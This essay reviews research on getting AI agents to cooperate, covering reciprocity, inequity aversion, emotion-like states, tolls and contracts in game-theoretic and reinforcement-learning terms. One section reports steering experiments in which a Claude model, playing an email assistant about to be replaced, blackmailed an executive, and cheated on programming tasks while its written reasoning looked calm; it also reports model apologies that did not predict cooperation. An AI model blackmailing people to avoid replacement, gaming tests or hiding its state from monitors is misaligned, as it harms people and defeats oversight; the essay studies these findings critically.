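The usual reply to the exploitation objection is that concern should be conditional. Tit-for-tat, which Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton made famous in the early 1980s, shows that a simple condition can give a lot of protection. Over 100 rounds against a permanent defector, it loses the first round by 0 to 5 and draws the rest at 1 each, finishing with 99 points to 104. It trails by an average of 0.05 points a round, compared with 4.99 for the agent with fixed concern. It also gives up no points when its partner cooperates.

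A selfish agent can also play tit-for-tat, so reciprocity alone doesn't show that an agent cares about others. *Why social preferences matter*, an economics article, distinguishes retaliation in a repeated game, which is a way to gain later, from reciprocity as a preference, which means responding in kind to friendly or hostile acts even when no material gain will follow. An agent with this preference would still repay cooperation in the last round, when a selfish agent no longer has a reason to cooperate.

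Here, a reciprocal agent is one whose concern weight changes with its partner's behaviour. Albarracin and colleagues propose letting an agent adjust its λ according to how considerate its partner seems, but they have not built such an agent. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) built something close to it in *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*.

Like the 2017 agents, theirs learns a Q-function (its estimate of future reward), and it also learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its own actions. It then applies its Q-function with the roles reversed to estimate roughly what it would earn in the partner's place. It trains a cooperative policy and a defecting policy at the same time. For the cooperative policy, it adds a multiple of that estimate to its own expected reward, and for the defecting policy, it subtracts a multiple of it. In effect,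 *w* is positive for the cooperative policy and negative for the defecting one.

The agent chooses between cooperating and defecting by keeping a running total of its partner's shortfalls. At each step, it compares the value of what its partner did with the value it would expect if the partner followed the cooperative policy. It adds any shortfall to the total and subtracts any surplus, but never lets the total fall below zero. When the total passes a set limit, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. This strategy resembles tit-for-tat but tolerates small lapses.

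Morri and colleagues tested both forms against PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which here maximised only its own reward. The possible payoffs in each round were 4, 3, 1 and 0 points. An agent that always used the cooperative policy earned 0.7 points a round, while the selfish learner earned 3.7. When the agent switched between policies, the two together earned 5.99 points out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of selfish learners. Switching worked almost as well when the agent had to learn both policies during play. The selfish learner never came to value the other agent's outcomes. It cooperated because defecting no longer earned it more, so the first view explains its side of the game.

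Switching depends on being able to identify who defected. The researchers limited the method to two players because the defector is then obvious and punishment affects no one else. A traffic jam with 50 contributors has no single defector to punish.

The method also did worse where the agents mainly needed to divide up work. In a small version of Clean Up where agents can temporarily knock each other out of the game, the switching agent attempted about 60,000 attacks over training, compared with 11,000 when two always-cooperative agents played each other. Its selfish partner cleaned somewhat more than usual, but the pair's total reward averaged 16, compared with 18 for an always-cooperative agent with a selfish partner and 14 for two selfish learners. Results varied a lot between the five runs, so this ranking is uncertain.

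### Dislike of inequality

Another way to make concern conditional is to base it on who is ahead. In 1999 two economists, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tried to explain why people exploit opportunities to free-ride, yet sustain cooperation once they can punish free riders, even though punishing is costly. They showed that the pattern makes sense if some people dislike unequal outcomes. For two players, such an agent maximises

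own payoff − α × (how far it is behind) − β × (how far it is ahead).

With more players, the agent averages each penalty over all the others.

This formula amounts to a concern weight, *w*, whose sign depends on whether the agent is ahead or behind. When the agent is ahead, the formula gives weight 1 − β to its own payoff and β to the other's, so *w* is positive and equals β / (1 − β). When it is behind, *w* is negative and equals −α / (1 + α), and the agent will give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's.

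In the traffic example, firm A gets 3 by holding back against a cooperator and 5 − 5β by releasing, so it cooperates if β exceeds 0.4, which again corresponds to a *w* of 2/3. Against a defector, it gets −5α by holding back and 1 by releasing, so it always defects. With β above 0.4, the prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each firm does best by matching what the other does. A firm that anticipates defection can protect itself, but fear remains, and two such firms that expect each other to defect will both do so.

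Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning at DeepMind. Agents in a game that unfolds over time collect rewards at different moments, so comparing their rewards step by step would be misleading. The researchers gave each agent a running score that gave recent rewards more weight than old ones, and applied the two penalties to differences between these scores. Groups of five agents played two games, Clean Up and Harvest, in which they could also fine one another. Each fine reduced the reward of the agent imposing it by 1 and the target's reward by 50.

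The two penalties worked in different games. In Clean Up, agents that disliked being ahead cooperated without needing fines, and two of the five regularly cleaned the river. In Harvest, dislike of being behind was more effective. A single agent with this dislike could keep the apples from running out by fining those that took too many. These fines greatly reduced the group's reward.

Hughes and colleagues argue that the penalties for inequality act as an early warning. Taking too many apples brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, so the connection is hard to learn. The penalty comes while the agent is still taking too many, and its benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed it. The payoff table can't show this effect, because concern for others changed what the agents could learn as well as what they were rewarded for.

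The researchers loosely call the dislike of being ahead guilt and the dislike of being behind envy. They admit that their "guilty" agents were "quite exploitable". These agents did not mind being behind, so they had no reason to resist a free rider, and they succeeded in Clean Up only when most of the group were guilty too.

### Unequal agents and unequal work

Inequity aversion treats any gap in rewards as a sign of bad behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how this goes wrong when agents differ. In one example, a prisoner with an earlier conviction gets five extra years in every outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. If this prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three, so comparing only their sentences makes the betrayer look like the one treated unfairly.

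The researchers found similar behaviour in trained agents. They ran Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such heavy penalties for being behind that they stopped moving. Under a related method, which rewards agents for keeping their own and others' rewards in balance, the low earners attacked the high earners to narrow the gap.

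Demir and colleagues therefore measure where each agent's running score falls between its own lowest and highest so far, and compare agents on that measure. Designers can also give a stronger social motive to agents whose actions affect others more. With these changes, both groups in Harvest cooperated more, and the targeted attacks stopped. This matters for AI managers because a bus operator and a parcel firm will never have equal rewards, and a junction controller that tried to equalise them could block the buses.

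Fairness also leaves out something that plain altruism provides. Two agents with nothing are perfectly equal. Wei and colleagues combine the two motives in one formula:

utility = (*a* × own^ρ + (1 − *a*) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here *a* sets how selfish the agent is. When ρ is 1, the formula is the familiar weighted sum, with *w* = (1 − *a*) / *a*. As ρ falls, the formula gives more weight to the worse-off agent's reward, and so to equality. The agents apply the formula to the rewards that follow an action, so cleaning gets credit for the apples it later produces.

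In a two-agent Clean Up where the cleaning tool failed half the time, agents that combined altruism with fairness both cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for agents with ordinary inequity aversion. Agents trained on the plain average of the two rewards, which amounts to *w* = 1, never shared the cleaning. One always cleaned while the other ate, and even though they were trained on the shared reward, together they collected about 40% less than the agents that combined both motives. Very high altruism, with *a* close to zero, also made both rewards and work much less equal. In Harvest, altruism produced most of the improvement and fairness added little.

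### What the agent must know about others

An agent can value another's outcome only if it can measure that outcome. Most of these experiments let agents see one another's rewards, which is easy in a simulation, but rival companies have little reason to share this information.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trains each agent to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. The agent then applies this model to what another agent sees and does, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. This estimate goes into an ordinary social preference, such as altruism or inequity aversion. In some versions, the agent also estimates how well the other agent is likely to do from its current position.

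One of the test games, Escape Room, shows why this can work. An agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever, but if at least half the group pulls at the same time, those waiting at the door earn 10 each. Selfish learners never pull the lever. An agent that has been through the door can recognise that another agent at the door is about to benefit, and the best versions of the method reached the highest possible total. However, the same agents pulled the lever and lost points every time. Adding a record of who had come out ahead in earlier games spread the losses across more agents, but reduced the total.

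In Clean Up with five agents, the estimates sometimes worked better than true rewards. Altruistic agents that saw true rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530, but the poorest agent earned nothing and two agents did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that used estimates and looked ahead collected about 12% fewer, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples. Mohamed and colleagues think looking ahead made the difference. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, unless the comparison includes the apples the cleaner will soon be able to eat.

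True rewards helped altruistic agents more in Harvest, where the estimates were least accurate. Inequity-averse agents given the true rewards did very badly there. Seven of them finished with an average total of −1,935, a result only fines could produce.

The methods ask for quite different information:

| Method | What the agent must know about others |
|---|---|
| Fixed concern (Albarracin and colleagues) | The partner's payoff in each outcome, and its past moves |
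| Switching between concern and hostility (Morri and colleagues) | The partner's actions and the full state of the game, which must be similar for both |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | Every agent's running score, at each step |
| Altruism with fairness (Wei and colleagues) | Every agent's rewards, during training |
| Fairness between unequal agents (Demir and colleagues) | How visible neighbours are doing on their own scales, and what those neighbours last heard about the rest |
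| Self-referenced concern (Mohamed and colleagues) | What the others see and do, during training |

None of these methods would be easy to arrange between rivals. A method that relies on neighbours' reports gives each neighbour a reason to exaggerate its difficulties, and Demir and colleagues did not test agents that lie. Self-referenced concern keeps rewards private, but to train their agents, competing taxi companies would have to share their vehicles' sensor records or use a common simulator. After training, each agent needs only its own observations.

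Cooperation also collapsed among the agents that had shared the cleaning evenly when Mohamed and colleagues let each agent see only the area around itself. These agents were judging others' prospects from small, unfamiliar parts of the map and reacting to differences that did not exist. Altruistic agents that used their estimates to decide which of their own actions deserved credit continued to cooperate.

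The method also assumes that others want what the agent wants. In another test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 points and the rest at 1. The agents still cooperated, but they did not give more apples to those who valued them more. A delivery van using this method would treat an ambulance's delay as no more serious than its own.

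## Third view: emotions make cooperation reliable

Concern for others gives an agent a reason to cooperate, but others won't trust the agent more for it unless they know about it. A selfish agent that cooperates to earn later rewards will stop in the last round. Supporters of the third view think that emotions solve both problems for people, and that states with the same function could solve them for machines.

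An emotion-like state might serve three functions. It might shift priorities quickly, as when fear makes a driver brake before thinking. It might bind later choices, so that an agent keeps a promise even when it would gain by breaking it. Or it might signal intentions, so that others can predict what the agent will do. Evidence that a state serves one function is not evidence that it serves another. For example, a fleet controller that abandons its parcel schedule when it detects a siren has shifted its priorities, but that gives a rival no evidence that it will honour an agreement over loading bays.

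### Guilt in a trust game

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank made the best-known argument that emotions bind people to cooperate. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises his claim that emotions act as commitment devices. Guilt keeps people from cheating when self-interest favours it, and anger drives them to punish cheats even at a loss to themselves.

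A trust game with invented payoffs shows how guilt can be profitable. An investor either keeps its money or entrusts it to a partner, who then shares the proceeds or keeps them all.

| | Investor gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Investor keeps the money | 5 | 5 |
| Investor trusts, partner shares | 10 | 10 |
| Investor trusts, partner grabs | 0 | 15 |

A selfish partner grabs, because 15 is more than 10. The investor foresees this and keeps the money, so each gets 5. Now suppose the partner would feel guilty about grabbing, which reduces its value to them from 15 to 15 − *g*. If *g* is more than 5, the partner does best by sharing. An investor who knows this will trust the partner, and both get 10. The partner is therefore better off being prone to guilt, even though guilt stops them from taking the full 15.

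The New York Review of Books, reviewing Frank's book, pointed to the apparent paradox that people do better for themselves by not calculating their own advantage. The example resolves this paradox because the gain comes from the investor's decision, which depends on what the investor believes about the partner. So guilt that nobody knows about would earn the partner nothing extra.

A concern weight above 0.5 would have the same effect in this game, because the partner would then value sharing at 10 + 10*w* and grabbing at only 15. Guilt is narrower than general concern because it applies only to harm the agent itself has done. A partner motivated only by guilt would not give money to an investor who had never trusted it, but a partner with enough concern might.

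### Why the guilt must be hard to fake

If investors can't tell partners apart, an investor who trusts gets 10 from a guilty partner and 0 from a shameless one. On average, that is better than a guaranteed 5 only if more than half of partners are guilty. As long as investors trust, shameless partners earn 15 and guilty ones 10. If owners copy whichever software earns most, shameless partners will spread until investors stop trusting anyone, and everyone will be back to 5.

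A visible sign of guilt can prevent this. Suppose two partners in every ten are guilty and both show the sign. If no shameless partner can imitate it, investors will trust only those who show it, and guilty partners will earn 10 while shameless ones earn 5. But if two of the eight shameless partners can fake the sign, an investor who sees it has only an even chance of meeting a guilty partner, and can expect to earn no more by investing than by keeping the money. If more than two can fake it, investors have no reason to trust partners who show it.

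If an investor must give up 1 point to find out a partner's type, checking is worthwhile only while fewer than 80% of partners are prone to guilt. Above that level, the risk of being cheated is too small to justify checking, so investors stop and cheats do well again. A mostly honest population will therefore tend to contain some cheats.

Philosophers have also questioned whether a rational agent could bind itself in this way. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as strategic signals*, interpret Frank's theory as a version of David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", which they say critics have demolished. Gauthier proposed that it can be rational to adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, and then to act on it even when defecting would benefit the agent more. The obvious objection is that an agent rational enough to adopt the disposition will also be rational enough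 to drop it once others trust the agent.

This reply is weaker for a machine whose designer sets its disposition. If a program loses more than 5 points of reward whenever it grabs, it has no incentive to do so, because sharing earns it more. But the owner could remove the penalty after the investor had handed over the money. Artificial guilt doesn't prevent this without something like a contract or code that others can inspect, which the fourth view relies on.

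### Anger and threats

Anger can make threats credible, just as guilt makes promises credible. Suppose the cheated investor can pay 2 points to take 8 from the partner. The partner would then finish with 7 after grabbing, less than the 10 it would get by sharing. But a selfish investor would not carry out the threat, because punishing the partner after the grab would only reduce the investor's own payoff from 0 to −2. If anger makes punishment worth more than 2 points to the investor, the threat becomes credible. A partner that knows this will share, and the investor will never have to punish.

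The same threat of credible anger can also support an unfair demand. If the investor would also punish an equal split, it could insist on 12 of the 20 points. The partner would accept the remaining 8, because it would get only 7 by grabbing and being punished. *Emotions*, a chapter by Collins on behavioural economics, illustrates the commitment idea with President Nixon's "Madman Theory", the plan to make North Vietnam believe he was capable of anything.

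Anger also does damage when it fails to deter. In the example, grabbing leaves the pair with 15 points in total, and punishment reduces that to 5. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Frank began his book with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfield and McCoy families, an act of revenge that provoked further revenge. Two automated traders with the same disposition could fall into a similar cycle after one misread order.

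Experiments with people suggest that anger can do harm even where retaliation is useful. In *The Influence of Anger on Strategic Cooperative Interactions*, Castagnetti, Massaro and Proto (2021) made participants angry before they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Angry participants earned less and used poorer strategies. The commitment argument is about the benefits of being known to have an angry disposition, so it allows for some episodes of anger that do harm. But a designer who builds that disposition into a system has to accept those episodes too.

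### Displays that people and programs act on

People respond to a machine's displays of emotion. Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against animated characters that all followed the same strategy but showed different facial expressions. People cooperated more with a character whose expressions suggested it wanted mutual cooperation. In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (2014), de Melo, Gratch and colleagues found that the same smile had opposite effects depending on context, and that people reacted worse to it when the other player was competitive. Written statements of how the character judged the situation influenced people as much as its face did.

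These experiments show that emotional displays can encourage cooperation and that designers can easily fake them. The characters' facial expressions changed people's choices even though the characters used the same strategy. For very little money, a company could add a remorseful face to a sales program designed to get as much as possible out of customers.

People's displays of emotion may be informative because real emotions produce them. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and predictive emotions*, studied strangers in a trust game in which some players broke promises. The emotions players reported after the outcome predicted who would apologise and who would trust again. Language models can write an apology that has no such link to what they do next.

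In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested this link in four commercial models. In each trial, two copies of one model were told how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise and could write a message of up to 30 words. Each then saw the other's message and chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

In some models, an apology predicted cooperation. After defecting against a cooperator, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in 73% of trials when it apologised and 41% when it did not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised and nearly always cooperated afterwards. Their partners cooperated less often, in 66% and 46% of trials respectively.

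Mistral Large 3's apologies were a much less reliable sign that it would cooperate. When both copies had defected, it cooperated in 49% of trials after apologising and in 94% when it did not apologise. It also apologised after being exploited, although it had done nothing wrong. In all 30 trials of this kind in which the copies knew only the latest outcome, both apologised and then defected.

A second experiment let the models compensate the other player when they apologized, by taking over some of that player's penalty points. The next table covers trials in which a copy had defected against a cooperator. The last two columns count only the trials in which the copy then took over points.

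| Model | Paid compensation | Average payment | Payer then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

Paying compensation did not make an apology a reliable sign of cooperation across models. Claude's apologies led to mutual cooperation less often with compensation (3 of 14) than without it (9 of 16). The models chose whether to pay, so the payment may not have caused these differences.

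The payoffs help explain why a costly apology is weak evidence of honesty. In the standard version of the game, players received 6 penalty points each if both defected and 2 each if both cooperated, while a player who exploited a cooperator received none. An apology that persuades the other player to cooperate therefore saves an honest agent 4 points and a cheat 6, so the cheat can give up more points to make it. A costly signal separates honest agents from cheats only if it is less worthwhile for cheats, which it was not here.

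### Guilt in learning agents

Evolutionary simulations have produced results similar to those of the trust-game analysis. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled guilt as a count of an agent's own transgressions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the count reached a threshold, the agent took a penalty, for example by apologising or punishing itself. Agents without guilt outcompeted those that took the penalty regardless of whom they were playing. Cooperation could flourish if guilty agents took the penalty only when a defecting partner did the same, so guilt had to depend on what an agent could see of others to succeed.

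Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2015) also built emotion into reinforcement learning in *Emotional Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Spatial Social Dilemmas*. They gave learners on a network an emotional layer that turned each learner's experiences into an internal reward. The learners could reach high levels of cooperation, but this depended on how the network connected them and how much they differed from one another. This is early evidence that emotion-like rewards can help learners cooperate in suitable conditions.

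Designers usually choose the strength of such rewards by hand. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate it from human data. They used records of 40 people who repeatedly chose between a safe sum and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well, and rated their happiness every few trials. If people feel guilt, a partner's bad result should lower their happiness more when they made the choice themselves than when the partner made it. Mehta and Shah estimated this difference at 1.118 and used it as the weight of a guilt penalty.

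The data barely constrain that number. Its standard error is 7.39, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about −13 to +16. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). If guilt had no effect, an estimate at least this high would still turn up 44% of the time. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the number as a working assumption.

They then trained pairs of agents that took turns choosing between a safe sum and a lottery for both. If the chooser picked the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average prize, the chooser lost the shortfall multiplied by the guilt weight.

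| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total return per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 46% | 18.4 |
| People in the original study | 48% | – |

Agents with heavier guilt weights took fewer risks with a partner's money, and the weight from human data came closest to the human rate. But Mehta and Shah trained each version only once, so the gap between 40% and 46% could easily be luck. Agents without guilt earned the highest total return, though part of that advantage probably comes from how returns were calculated. The researchers attribute it to the absence of penalties, which suggests that the totals include them.

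The experiment also does not test Frank's argument. No agent had to decide whether to trust another, so guilt could not offset its disadvantages by attracting partners.

### What induced emotions do to language models

Language models learn from human writing, in which angry and guilty people behave differently from calm ones. Researchers can test whether this affects a model's decisions in two main ways. They can tell the model in its instructions that it is in some emotional state, or alter its internal activity directly, which is called steering.

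Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024), in *EAI*, used instructions to induce five emotions in models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one of their tests, the model played a company's email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In another, it faced programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating.

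| State | Effect on behaviour | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | More cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Mozikov and colleagues |
| Fear | More defection in the prisoner's dilemma | Mozikov and colleagues |
| Disgust | More free-riding on others' contributions | Mozikov and colleagues |
| Anger | More defection and free-riding; more blackmail at moderate strength | Mozikov and colleagues; Sofroniew and colleagues |
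| Desperation | More blackmail and more cheating on programming tasks | Sofroniew and colleagues |
| Calm | Less blackmail and less cheating | Sofroniew and colleagues |
| Nervousness | More blackmail when researchers reduced it | Sofroniew and colleagues |

The effects could be large. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* reports that the blackmail rate rose from 22% to 72% when the researchers strengthened desperation and suppressed calm, and fell to 0% when they did the reverse. These figures come from an early version of the model, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone. With strong anger, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which lost it its leverage. Self-defeating retaliation of this kind makes a threat credible, but nobody should want an assistant to blackmail people.

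Smaller models respond less predictably. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered models towards six emotions in seven kinds of game. Happiness and surprise more often increased trust and cooperation, while anger and disgust more often led to avoidance or punishment. In a bidding game where players can keep spending to try to recover earlier losses, several models moved in the opposite direction from what research on people predicts.

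A comparison in the same study weakens the case for using emotion to control models. In one model, Qwen2.5-3B, steering towards emotions during step-by-step reasoning moved answers by an average of 30% of the possible range, while steering in random directions moved them by 31%. Emotion steering pushed answers slightly more in the direction expected of humans, but the net shift was about 2% of the range. Much of what looks like sensitivity to emotion may therefore be sensitivity to any interference.

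Lin and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made 18 of 23 models more susceptible to emotional steering. They suggest that reasoning gives an early bias more chances to grow. Reasoning often increased the effect of random steering too, so this added susceptibility is probably not specific to emotion. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that induced emotion had no stable average effect on a gambling task in which players learn over many rounds which decks of cards pay best. Chance differences between games were mostly larger than differences between emotions.

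### Outrage at any price

Some models appear to have the punitive side of anger without prompting. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people as onlookers in a game. One player divides 30 points with another, and the onlooker, who has 10 points, can then pay between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The main comparison involved 1,017 people and 4,068 agents, each a model playing an assigned persona.

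People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishing took more of their own points. The models generally accepted 15–15 but punished 16–14 almost as readily as worse splits. They also gave less weight to how many points punishing took. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. An agent like this makes a very credible threat, but it may spend most of its own points to destroy someone else's 16 because of a 2-point gap.

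When Liu and colleagues asked people and models to rate their emotions before deciding, both punished more. The researchers take this as evidence that emotion guides the models' choices. A simpler possibility is that a model's report of strong displeasure becomes part of the text from which it produces its decision, which may make it more likely to punish, consistent with that report. Either way, developers should be wary of asking a model that enforces rules how it feels about a violation.

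### Do these states work like emotions?

The Anthropic experiments are the best evidence that a model's internal states can shift its priorities. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity on a scale like the one used for chess players. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, while steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303.

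In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross argue that this falls short of emotion. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions for a whole episode. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the model's states only alter what it writes, as any other feature of the context would. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. Its representations follow whichever emotion matters to the current passage, although the model can look back at earlier representations.

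For an AI manager, a change in priorities may be enough, whether or not psychologists call it an emotion. Persistence matters more when the state has to bind the AI to a promise. In the trust game, guilt can hold a player to a promise only if the player feels or at least foresees it when the chance to grab the money comes, which may be long after the promise was made. A state that fades when the subject changes would not do this reliably.

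In the experiments, steering the model towards desperation increased cheating, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. In those cases, a partner who judged the model by its words would have had no warning. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor the internal states directly, and warn that training a model not to express emotion might teach it to hide the state instead. Monitoring would provide a signal that is harder to fake than an apology, but a rival firm would rarely have the necessary access to the model's internals.

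### Empathy for the near and visible

The psychologist Paul Bloom objects to relying on empathy even when it is sincere. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares it to a spotlight that shows a few people vividly and leaves everyone else in the dark. People feel more for those who are close to them or like them, and one suffering child can move them more than a statistic about thousands. By empathy, Bloom means sharing others' feelings. He recommends compassion guided by reasoning instead, which is closer to valuing others' welfare, as proposed in the second view.

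This bias would matter for a traffic controller. Suppose a controller could save one driver at its own junction 60 seconds by adding 1 second to the trips of 200 drivers elsewhere. If it responded most strongly to distress it could detect, it would make the change and add 140 seconds to total travel time, whereas a controller that weighted every driver's time equally would not. A controller could acquire this bias without feeling anything, for example from training on complaints, which come from people who notice their delay and know whom to blame.

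Defenders of empathy can reply that an imperfect motive is better than none, and that an agent may need to work out how others feel to help them. But a designer who can directly set how much each person's interests count has little reason to copy human empathy along with its favouritism.

### Would an AI without emotion act like a psychopath?

Route Fifty's *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea*, a commentary republished from The Conversation, argues that an AI that lacks emotion, empathy and a moral compass is "the perfect psychopath". In one of its examples, an AI told to solve the climate crisis decides to reduce the human population.

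Simple learning agents offer a direct test of this view because nothing in them resembles emotion. Many behave callously when their rewards count only their own outcomes. In the game Gathering, for example, agents removed their rivals to get more apples. Albarracin and colleagues' considerate agents had no emotions either, but they cooperated reliably with their own kind because their objectives gave weight to others.

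Language models are a less clean test because they do have emotion-like states. Their record on cooperation is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, though it notes that GPT-4 would defect permanently after its partner defected once. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models become free-riders in games where players contribute to a common fund.

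Researchers can also change a model's generosity without inducing an emotion. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a steering direction from a game about giving money away and applied it to a trust game. Steering the model one way raised its average investment from 16.4% of its money to 43.2%, and steering it the other way lowered the average to 2.8%. The same steering hardly changed its answers to reasoning puzzles.

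The psychopath claim is therefore right about a system that gives no weight to people's welfare, but wrong that emotion is the only remedy. In Anthropic's results, nervousness seems to have held the model back from blackmail, which is broadly consistent with the commentary, but desperation and moderate anger made blackmail more likely. In the climate example, the instruction is at fault because it counts emissions and leaves out the people. Guilt would prevent the disaster only if designers made it respond to harming people, which would require them to specify the same concern that the instruction omitted.

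## Fourth view: prices, contracts and rules can do the work

The fourth view leaves agents selfish and changes their incentives. A fleet controller that has to pay for the delay it causes has a reason to cause less, so it doesn't need sympathy or guilt. A city can impose the payment, or the agents can agree on it among themselves. Either way, people can read and correct the rule more easily than they could an agent's disposition.

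### A toll on the short road

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920, though the figures here are illustrative. Many drivers travel between the same two towns and can choose between two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it and 60 if all do.

The short road is never slower than the long one, so selfish drivers all take it and each spends 60 minutes. If half took the long road instead, that half would still spend 60 minutes and the other half would spend 30, so the average would fall to 45 and nobody would be worse off. But this split would not last, because any driver on the long road could save about 30 minutes by switching.

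The price of anarchy measures this kind of loss. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) defines it as total travel time when all drivers choose selfishly, divided by the total that a central planner could achieve. For Pigou's two roads, it is 60/45, or 4/3. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) cites Tim Roughgarden's proof that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and each road's travel time is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Pigou's example reaches that limit. The ratio can be higher where delays rise more steeply, as on a road close to capacity.

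The toll that prevents the loss equals the external cost of a trip, which is the total delay it causes other drivers. With *N* drivers in total and a share *x* of them on the short road, one more driver there lengthens each trip on that road by 60/*N* minutes. This affects *xN* drivers, so the total delay is 60*x* minutes, or 30 minutes at the even split. Suppose the city charges a toll that drivers dislike as much as losing 30 minutes. Taking the short road is then as bad for them as a trip of 60*x* + 30 minutes. This equals the long road's 60 minutes when *x* is one half, so selfish drivers split evenly.

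The toll alone makes no driver better off. Those on the long road still spend 60 minutes, and those on the short road spend 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30. The whole saving, worth an average of 15 minutes per driver, goes to the city as revenue. Drivers benefit only if the city returns the money or spends it on something they value.

### The same choices from concern

Suppose instead that there is no toll and every driver has a concern weight *w*. A driver on the short road then counts its own 60*x* minutes plus *w* times the 60*x* minutes of delay it causes others. Traffic settles where 60*x*(1 + *w*) = 60, so the share on the short road is 1/(1 + *w*).

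| Concern weight | Toll with the same effect (minutes) | Share on the short road | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 60.0 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 80% | 50.4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 67% | 46.7 |
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 45.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 33% | 46.7 |

Drivers who care about others as much as themselves make the same choices as drivers who pay a correct toll, so an observer could not tell the two apart from the traffic alone. Drivers with half that concern achieve almost nine tenths of the saving. Drivers who care twice as much about others as about themselves do no better than those with half concern, because too few of them use the short road.

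The two remedies place the burden on different drivers. A toll falls on whoever uses the short road. If half the drivers have a weight of 1 and the other half are selfish, the average trip also takes 45 minutes, but the considerate drivers all spend 60 minutes and the selfish ones 30. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, found that on other networks a mix of fully altruistic and fully selfish traffic can cause more total delay than fully selfish traffic, and that the worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. A city that can charge every vehicle avoids this problem.

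Critics of tolls point out that a city has to measure a harm before it can charge for it. Congestion is relatively easy to measure. When a road's travel time rises in proportion to its traffic, the total delay a trip causes other drivers equals its own delay compared with an empty road. The city can observe that delay and adjust the toll to match. It also has room for error, since the table shows that a toll a third too high or too low adds less than two minutes to the average trip. But a toll based on delay leaves out noise and danger to pedestrians. Considerate agents would face the same difficulty, because they too must know what harm they do.

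Converting minutes into money is harder to defend, because a flat toll reserves the short road for the drivers willing to pay the most for it. A low-paid worker in a hurry may lose out to a wealthy driver with time to spare.

### Contracts between learning agents

A toll needs an authority to impose it. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let reinforcement learners impose charges on themselves. One agent proposes a contract, a rule for moving reward between agents according to what they do. If all the others accept, the contract binds everyone for the rest of the game; otherwise, they play the original game. Agents under a contract can still take any action, but the contract changes the rewards they receive.

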